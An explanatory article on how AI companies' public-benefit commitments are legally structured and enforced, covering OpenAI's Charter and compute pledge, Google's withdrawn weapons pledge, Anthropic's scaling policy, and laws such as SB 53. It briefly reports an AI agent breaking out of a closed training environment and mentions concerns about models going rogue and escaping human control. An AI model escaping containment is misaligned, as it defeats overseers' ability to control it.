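# Legal forms of public-benefit commitment in AI companies and research organisations

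## Legal terms, and which AI organisations use which form

A public-benefit commitment is an organisation's promise to serve the public, alongside its owners or instead of them. Most of the leading AI companies have made one. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in 2018 that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Lévesque (2026) compares the three statements in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and calls their aspirations "remarkably similar".

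A mission statement, a short public sentence about what an organisation is for, binds nobody unless a legal document or a law gives it force. The mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic differ greatly in legal status. Google DeepMind's is on a web page, which the company can quickly rewrite. OpenAI's comes from its Charter, a statement of principles that the company chose to publish. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, the document a company files with a US state to come into existence. Changing that normally takes a vote of the directors, a vote of the stockholders and a new filing.

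Much of the relevant law is Delaware law. OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in California but are incorporated in Delaware, and the law of the state of incorporation determines what duties directors owe and to whom.

### Companies with owners

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its stockholders own shares, which carry a claim on the company's profits and usually a vote. They elect a board of directors, which makes the largest decisions and hires a chief executive to run the business. The certificate of incorporation sets out the classes of shares, the votes each class carries, and the company's purpose. In an ordinary corporation, the purpose clause generally allows any lawful business and does not commit the company to benefiting the public.

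Control of a young company usually shifts from its founders to its investors as it raises more money, according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026). Each investor that leads a large financing round tends to take a board seat, and investors often hold vetoes over major decisions well before they have a majority. Some AI companies have broken this pattern by giving the power to choose directors to a guardian body, meaning a trust, foundation or set of directors whose job is to protect the mission against investors.

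Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk had offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing to sell would have breached their duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

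Directors of ordinary corporations do not have to maximise profit in every decision. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, they must seek the best price for stockholders when they sell control for cash, but they have far more discretion in running the business. Weiss argues that they may give weight to safety and ethics wherever they can plausibly connect them with the company's long-term value, and that courts rarely second-guess such decisions. Lawsuits of this kind are also uncommon in Silicon Valley, where an investor who sues founders risks a bad reputation among future founders.

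### Organisations without owners

A nonprofit corporation also has a certificate and a board, but no stockholders. It may charge for its work, run a surplus and pay its staff, but it may not distribute the surplus to insiders, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reproduces its 2015 certificate, under which the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

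The rule that protects a nonprofit's mission also shuts out most of the money, because a nonprofit has no shares to offer investors or employees. Venture capital funds, as Weiss explains, expect most of their startups to fail and count on enormous returns from a few, while startup employees accept lower salaries in exchange for shares that may become very valuable. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) treats OpenAI as the test of whether a tax-exempt charity can combine public benefit with private profit. It concludes that OpenAI found it could not, because the company held that its public good required more private profit than the tax exemption allows.

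A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2025). The name is easily confused with "nonprofit public benefit corporation", California's term for many of its charities, which have no stockholders.

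### Why standing matters

Only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, can enforce a duty in court. Courts turn away anyone else, however strong their case. Stockholders of an ordinary corporation can sue its directors on the company's behalf. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so this task falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who in the United States also oversees charities for the public.

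People outside the company are in a weaker position. After a product injures them, they can sue for the injury under ordinary liability law, but they generally cannot sue the directors for breaching their duty by approving the product. OpenAI's statement about a fiduciary duty to humanity does not by itself give anyone the right to sue.

Even a case that reaches court may end without a ruling on the promise. Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and to undo its conversion to a for-profit business. In 2026, a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

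### Four questions to ask of any commitment

These distinctions come down to four questions, which apply equally to a web page, a certificate and a trust.

1. To whom does the organisation owe the commitment? The answer may be its stockholders, a charitable purpose, a state government, or no one.
2. Who can enforce it? This covers standing, and also powers that need no court, such as the power to dismiss directors.
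3. Who can change it? If the people whom a promise restrains can repeal it by themselves, it restrains them only for as long as they like.
4. What counts as a breach? "Publish a report every year" has a clear answer. "Benefit humanity" does not, and the experts in ABC News' report thought that Anthropic's wording leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure its own success.

A public-benefit commitment in a company's founding document can be short-lived if the company has the power to amend it. At xAI, Musk's AI company, the commitment lasted about thirteen months. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, traced the changes through the company's filings in Nevada. xAI incorporated in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit. A month later it amended its founding document to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, with the purpose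 of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended the document again to drop the status. It did not announce the change, so hardly anyone outside the company knew about it or could object. A year later, in its litigation against OpenAI, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

### A running case: the six-month delay

An invented case makes the forms easier to compare. The board of an AI company learns that delaying a new model by six months would lower a risk to people outside the company but cost the investors $10 billion. The directors believe both estimates. No law forbids the release, and the people at risk own no shares and have no contract with the company.

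Weiss separates conflict problems, where managers see a danger but put something else first, from competence problems, where they fail to see the danger or misjudge it. Outside directors with no money at stake may help with conflict problems but do worse on competence problems, because they know less about the technology than the founders do. The case deliberately leaves out competence problems. The board already knows the facts, so the only question is whose interests it must serve.

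The directors of an ordinary corporation may delay releasing the model. They can reason that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so waiting protects the company's long-run value, and a court would very probably defer to that judgement. (Their position would be weaker if their minutes recorded that the delay could never benefit stockholders and that they chose it anyway.) They may also release the model at once, and the people exposed to the risk could not challenge the decision as a breach of the directors' duty. Because the ordinary form already permits caution, a public-benefit commitment makes a legal difference here only if it obliges the board to weigh the risk to outsiders, gives someone a means of enforcing that obligation, or changes who sits on the board.

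That last route may be the most important. As ProMarket has argued, an AI laboratory's board needs wide discretion over key decisions under any structure, so a social purpose ultimately depends on who the directors are and what incentives they face. OpenAI's legal form comes closest to dictating the board's decision. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the company's restructuring, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. If the six-month delay counts as such a decision, they would have to disregard the $10 billion.

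A $10 billion loss would also matter more to some companies than to others. Anthropic started trading on the stock market in November 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so the loss would be less than 1% of its value. Thinking Machines Lab, a much younger developer, has been in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. For a company worth $40 billion, the same loss would be a quarter of its value and might decide whether it survives. Weiss's warning about guardian bodies applies most strongly to a company in that position. Even a well-meaning body may give way to the investors who supply the money and computing power if the company would otherwise fail.

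### Who uses which form at the end of 2026

Public-benefit forms are rare among AI companies. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris found only 4 nonprofits or benefit corporations among 96 US startups in a database of generative-AI companies. That count dates from when xAI was still considered a benefit corporation. Of the eight large developers that the Future of Life Institute described in June 2026, two, OpenAI and Anthropic, were public benefit corporations (PBCs). Weiss attributes the general preference for ordinary Delaware corporations to tax, lower transaction costs and investor expectations.

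OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025 through a recapitalisation, a change in who holds what kind of shares. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The Foundation nevertheless appoints the whole board, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) explained. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing without settling on a date. Anthropic listed before OpenAI and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic remains a PBC, and a separate trust can choose a growing share of its directors, ultimately most of them.

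xAI no longer stands alone. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced its acquisition in February 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), and SpaceX itself went public in June.

Two companies founded by former OpenAI leaders appear to have taken different legal forms. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* identifies it as a PBC. The company's *Inkling* (2026) gives its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment", a narrower aim than benefiting humanity. In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which Fortune (2024) called a commercial enterprise. Its website describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Weiss read this as a possible hint of an unusual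 structure, but the website's wording does not establish one.

The research bodies in the table are all nonprofits. The Allen Institute for AI builds and releases open models, METR measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the risk that AI more capable than humans would escape human control.

| Organisation | Legal form, December 2026 | Where its public promise sits |
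|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit foundation | Certificate of incorporation, Charter, and agreements with two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC, with a trust that chooses directors | Certificate of incorporation and trust |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Website |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed for-profit company | No benefit-corporation status since May 2024 |
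| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC | Certificate of incorporation; separate mission statement on its website |
| Safe Superintelligence | For-profit company; any special structure unconfirmed | Website |
| Allen Institute for AI, METR, MIRI | Nonprofits | Founding documents and tax filings |

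## Mission statements, charters and public pledges

The weakest kind of public-benefit commitment is a published sentence, list of principles or policy that is not backed by a certificate, contract or trust. The company can usually withdraw it without anyone's approval. Consumer-protection and securities law can give it legal force, but only in particular circumstances.

Some published commitments are much easier to break than others. An aim, such as "benefit humanity", states an outcome the company hopes for, and almost any decision can be reconciled with it. A conditional promise specifies an act and the circumstances that require it. The company can break such a promise, but someone first has to judge whether the circumstances have arisen. A measurable pledge sets an amount, a date or a test result, so an outsider with the right data could tell whether the company kept it.

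Suppose a company's board is weighing a six-month delay to a model's release against a $10 billion loss. If the company has published the aim of "developing AI responsibly", the board can release the model or wait, and claim to have honoured the aim either way. If the company has promised to hold back any model that poses a "serious risk" to outsiders, a board that wants to release must argue that the risk is not serious. If it has pledged to publish an outside safety test at least 180 days before every release, anyone can check the dates to see whether it kept the pledge. But a visible breach does not by itself give anyone standing to sue.

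### OpenAI's Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. The Charter begins with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The rest of the Charter consists of four groups of principles.

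Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits in its Charter to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". These are aims, and OpenAI decides what counts as harm to humanity and how much concentration is undue. The sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity is also an aim.

The second group, "long-term safety", commits OpenAI to doing safety research and promoting its use across the field. It also addresses OpenAI's worry that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

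In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Few companies promise to help a competitor win, and a company could plainly break this promise. But OpenAI itself judges whether the other project has good values, is careful enough and is close enough to success. The charter's trigger of a better-than-even chance of success within two years is only an example, and the details are left to case-by-case agreements, which the other project would also have to accept. OpenAI also has no obligation under the promise to stop competing as long as it believes it will build AGI first.

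A board that wanted to keep competing could instead cite the third group, "technical leadership", in which OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The last group, "cooperative orientation", commits OpenAI to work with other institutions and provide public goods, though OpenAI warns that it expects to publish less of its research in future.

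A contract can undercut a public promise that isn't legally binding. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker account of OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher and now Anthropic's chief executive, had given Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve the stop-and-assist clause. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud; Altman does not remember the exchange. The veto did not cancel the promise outright, because OpenAI could still have assisted another project without merging with it. But it gave Microsoft an enforceable right to block a merger, which would have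 been the most complete way to keep the promise, and nobody had a legal right to make OpenAI keep it.

### Does OpenAI owe humanity a fiduciary duty?

"Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" uses the language of law. Fiduciary duties normally arise when one party accepts power over another's affairs, as when a trustee holds property for a beneficiary or a director manages a corporation. Someone also normally has standing to sue over a breach.

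The OpenAI Charter's sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" very probably creates no fiduciary duty by itself. "Our" could mean the corporation, its directors or everyone who works there. Humanity never gave OpenAI property or authority, and it cannot appear in court. The standard of loyalty is also lower than a trustee's. A trustee generally may not act under a conflict of interest without the beneficiary's consent or a court's approval, whereas OpenAI promised only to act diligently to "minimize" conflicts that could compromise broad benefit.

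In 2018 OpenAI's directors owed duties to a nonprofit with a public purpose, and an attorney general could enforce them. OpenAI's Charter may have been a loose description of those duties, but they came from the certificate of incorporation and nonprofit law. They would have existed without the Charter, and deleting it would not end them. At most, a court might read the Charter as evidence of how OpenAI understood its own purpose.

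### The Charter beside the newer principles

OpenAI kept its Charter, including the promise to stop and assist, after its restructuring in October 2025. Six months later it published a second set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission sentence and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post does not mention the Charter, a fiduciary duty or a promise to stop competing.

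Altman wants OpenAI to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", which is close to the Charter's line on concentrated power. He adds that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone. The newer text is much weaker than the Charter on competition. Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not commit OpenAI to giving up its own attempt to build AGI.

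Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the 2026 principles were meant to replace the Charter, OpenAI should have said so and explained why. If they were not, OpenAI has two sets of principles and no published rule for which prevails when they conflict. The Charter is still a published OpenAI commitment, but Altman no longer uses it to explain the company's choices.

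### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

Tax-exempt organisations in the United States file a yearly public return, Form 990, which includes a description of their mission. Gioino (2026) compared OpenAI's nine returns in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* and found six different wordings.

| Tax years | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
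| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence on openly sharing plans |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission becomes to build general-purpose AI; OpenAI itself will develop and deploy safe AI, where before it would help the world build it |
| 2022–2023 | The AI is to be AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with nothing on safety or financial return |

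The last change, in a tax return released in November 2025, drew attention because it removed the word "safely". That word had first appeared in the 2022 return, although every earlier version had mentioned "safe" AI. The same edit removed a phrase, present from the start, about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. That deletion seems at least as significant, because the company was taking on investors with uncapped profits.

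When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it said that it had rephrased the mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It also pointed to its plan to achieve the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School who first noticed the change, did not accept this. Gioino reported that Ebrahim thinks the changes signal that OpenAI is putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. Ebrahim also argued that if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the restructuring, linked the deletion to the closure of four safety teams. The link is loose, because OpenAI disbanded one of the four, the Superalignment team, in May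 2024, well before the new wording appeared.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies AI companies' governance, is much less worried. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him calling the removal "not that consequential". State attorneys general still require the OpenAI Foundation to focus on safety and security, and the Foundation can veto decisions on those matters.

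OpenAI's founding document supports Fried on the law. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose the restructuring, quotes the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That wording does not include "safely", and it matches both the Charter's mission sentence and the new tax wording. So OpenAI deleted the word from a description of its purpose, not from the purpose clause itself. Ebrahim's point about accountability still has some weight, because Fried's reassurance depends on agreements that OpenAI could try to renegotiate. Fried thinks it might do so if its structure hindered a stock-market listing at a good price.

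### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute means computing power, chiefly the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and researchers need it to test ideas on large models.

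Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. All said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Five of the six said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the beginning. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

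OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a reply to US senators later in 2024, it gave a different account of the pledge, writing that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

Whether OpenAI broke its word depends on details that the announcement left open:

- The recipient. The opening of the announcement ties the computing power to the new team. Further down, OpenAI assigned it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. That wording partly supports the reply to the senators, but superintelligence alignment is a much narrower field than AI safety in general.
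- The total. OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed quantity. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge, and later has 1,000. It owes 20 units, which is only 2% of the new total.
- The schedule. The pledge ran for four years, to July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether this meant 5% a year, 20% every year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest at the end.

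The most natural reading of the pledge is as a promise to the team. On that reading, OpenAI broke it, because the team got far less than its share before it ceased to exist. On the broadest reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfil the pledge, and outsiders could check whether it had done so only if it published how it had allocated its resources. The percentage made the pledge look measurable, but OpenAI never specified how to measure it.

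### Google's motto and its weapons pledge

Google's "Don't be evil" is probably the best-known corporate aim in the technology industry. The founders used it in their 2004 letter to prospective stockholders, where they argued that a company that does good things for the world serves its stockholders better in the long run. In 2018 Google removed the phrase from the opening of its code of conduct, where it had been for years, but kept it in the closing line. Because Google had never defined "evil", the edit changed little beyond the document's tone.

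Google's AI Principles, which chief executive Sundar Pichai published on 7 June 2018, listed specific applications that the company would not pursue. Pichai was responding to protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google would continue to work with the military in other areas. The phrase "principal purpose" was open to dispute, but a contract to build a missile guidance system would clearly have breached the pledge.

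On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the removal in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

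Google could withdraw its weapons promise instead of breaking it. Removing the list that contained the promise required no approval from Google's stockholders or any public authority, and the employees whose protest had prompted the list had no vote on its removal.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has revised its main safety policy more often and more openly than either of the other two companies. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a "voluntary framework", first appeared in September 2023. It linked the safeguards the company must have in place to the dangers a model might pose. Anthropic promised to pause training, an expensive step, if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

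In October 2024, Anthropic made a major revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy, giving itself more flexibility in assessing risks but keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and separated the steps it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

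That argument may well be right about the effects of a lone pause. But competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing. If the promise lapses whenever keeping it would mean falling behind, it restrains the company only when the company has little to lose by pausing.

Smaller revisions soon followed. Anthropic lists version 3.2 from 29 April 2026, version 3.3 from 26 May and version 3.4 from 8 July. It publishes a marked-up copy of each, so readers can see which words changed. OpenAI's tax returns don't mark changes, so readers have to compare one year's return with the next. Anthropic also has a procedure for staff to report breaches of the policy, with protection against retaliation.

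Anthropic also publishes dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and one of them is a good example of a measurable pledge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 February 2026 the company set a target for testing the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, it would have an internal method of finding ways around these filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. A report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

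The goal has a date, a benchmark and, unlike the 20% pledge, a stated method of checking whether the company met it. Anthropic still chose the goal, ran the test and judged the result, and it can modify its goals as long as it records the change. Its next dated commitment is looser. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Outsiders can check whether a framework appears on time, but the deadline does not determine how strict it has to be.

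### Scoring companies on their promises

These cases come from three prominent companies, and people remember broken promises better than kept ones. A systematic count helps correct for this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on safety.

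The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They gave each company one point for every indicator with sufficient public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

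The scores measure public evidence of compliance, so they do not show that companies kept about half their promises. A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence, and the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security might have good reason not to publicize it. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights largely do not develop models, and Apple had been a signatory for only five months. A high score does not show that the promise changed anything, since a company may get credit for something it would have done anyway. OpenAI's first-place score also does not cover the 20% pledge, which was not among the White House commitments.

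Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the promises and that the text did not specify what evidence would show that a company had complied. They recommend precise goals, commitments tailored to each company's activities, and a public report, for instance six months after signing. These changes would make breaches easier to detect but would not penalise them.

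### The proposal of 30 November 2026

In a recent statement of this kind, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) describes the statement's two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI laboratories should agree on limits, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A laboratory should also have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

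OpenAI had made a similar suggestion in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. The 2026 proposal would limit what the models can do. It suggests perplexity as a measure, which scores how well a model predicts text. A lower score means the model gave a higher probability to the words that actually came next.

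Very little in the proposal is specific enough to be broken yet. Keeping people in control is an aim, not a specific commitment. The preference for never building superintelligence over losing control of it resembles a conditional promise, but OpenAI would judge whether its own system met the condition, and if it judged wrongly, it might be too late for anyone to complain. The thresholds could become measurable pledges, since perplexity is a number. However, Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the post as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

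That criticism is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman wrote the document as a first proposal. OpenAI also says it suspended both training and tests of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. The company wants shared rules so that laboratories that take such steps do not fall behind. Anthropic gave much the same problem as its reason for abandoning the unilateral pause.

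A laboratory could breach the proposal only if the laboratories signed a specific commitment, such as not to train a model past a stated perplexity score on a stated set of texts until a named auditor has approved its safeguards. If that agreement were a binding contract, the other signatories could sue a laboratory that broke it, but the public could not unless the agreement or a law gave it that right. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already gone further than the November post in an essay published on 6 September. According to Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until such standards or a binding agreement exist, OpenAI's competitors, its users and the public can criticise the company for ignoring its own proposal, but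 the proposal gives them no legal claim against it.

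## When the law enforces a published promise

A company can be liable for statements on its website even without a signed contract. Most of the relevant law punishes misleading statements rather than broken promises. Google withdrew its weapons pledge openly in 2025, so it probably deceived nobody. If it had left the pledge on its website while building missile guidance systems, it would have been telling customers and investors something false.

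### Deceptive business practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. A practice can also be unfair without any false statement if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

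Only the FTC can sue under section 5, and a first offence usually costs little. The FTC typically obtains an order to stop, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision sharply limited its power to recover customers' money. A company that then violates the order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about who could see their information, accepting an order but paying no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

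Section 5 of the FTC Act covers companies that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, so it leaves out most charities. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it published its Charter, and it would have had a good argument that the FTC had no jurisdiction over it. OpenAI Group PBC cannot make that argument because it is a for-profit company.

California's Unfair Competition Law, which starts at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, is broader. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other law. It is fraudulent if members of the public are likely to be deceived, whether or not the company meant to deceive. Courts disagree about the test for unfairness, but a common version weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

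The state attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law without showing that anyone lost money. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. They can win a court order or their money back, but not damages. Only government plaintiffs can seek civil penalties, which go up to $2,500 per violation. The total can be large when a court counts each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

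Other states have similar laws with different penalties. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued the company on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Each state filed its own case, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share large identical passages.

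### Laws written for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a published promise binding in itself. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates, regardless of how powerful their models are.

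SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to follow that framework. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

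Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general does not have to show that a breach of the framework misled anyone. But SB 53 lets the developer decide how strict the framework is. The developer may also weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

An early accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of one of these frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model going rogue if it poses a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the new model had crossed that threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group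 had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". Under SB 53, ambiguous wording makes a breach harder to prove and a mistaken claim of compliance easier to defend as reasonable. The Midas Project cannot itself bring a case under the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

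The European Union's AI Act depends less on what companies choose to promise. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

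OpenAI has written to California's governor to ask for a stricter SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. It sent the letter after the Hugging Face incident, discussed below.

### Promises to investors

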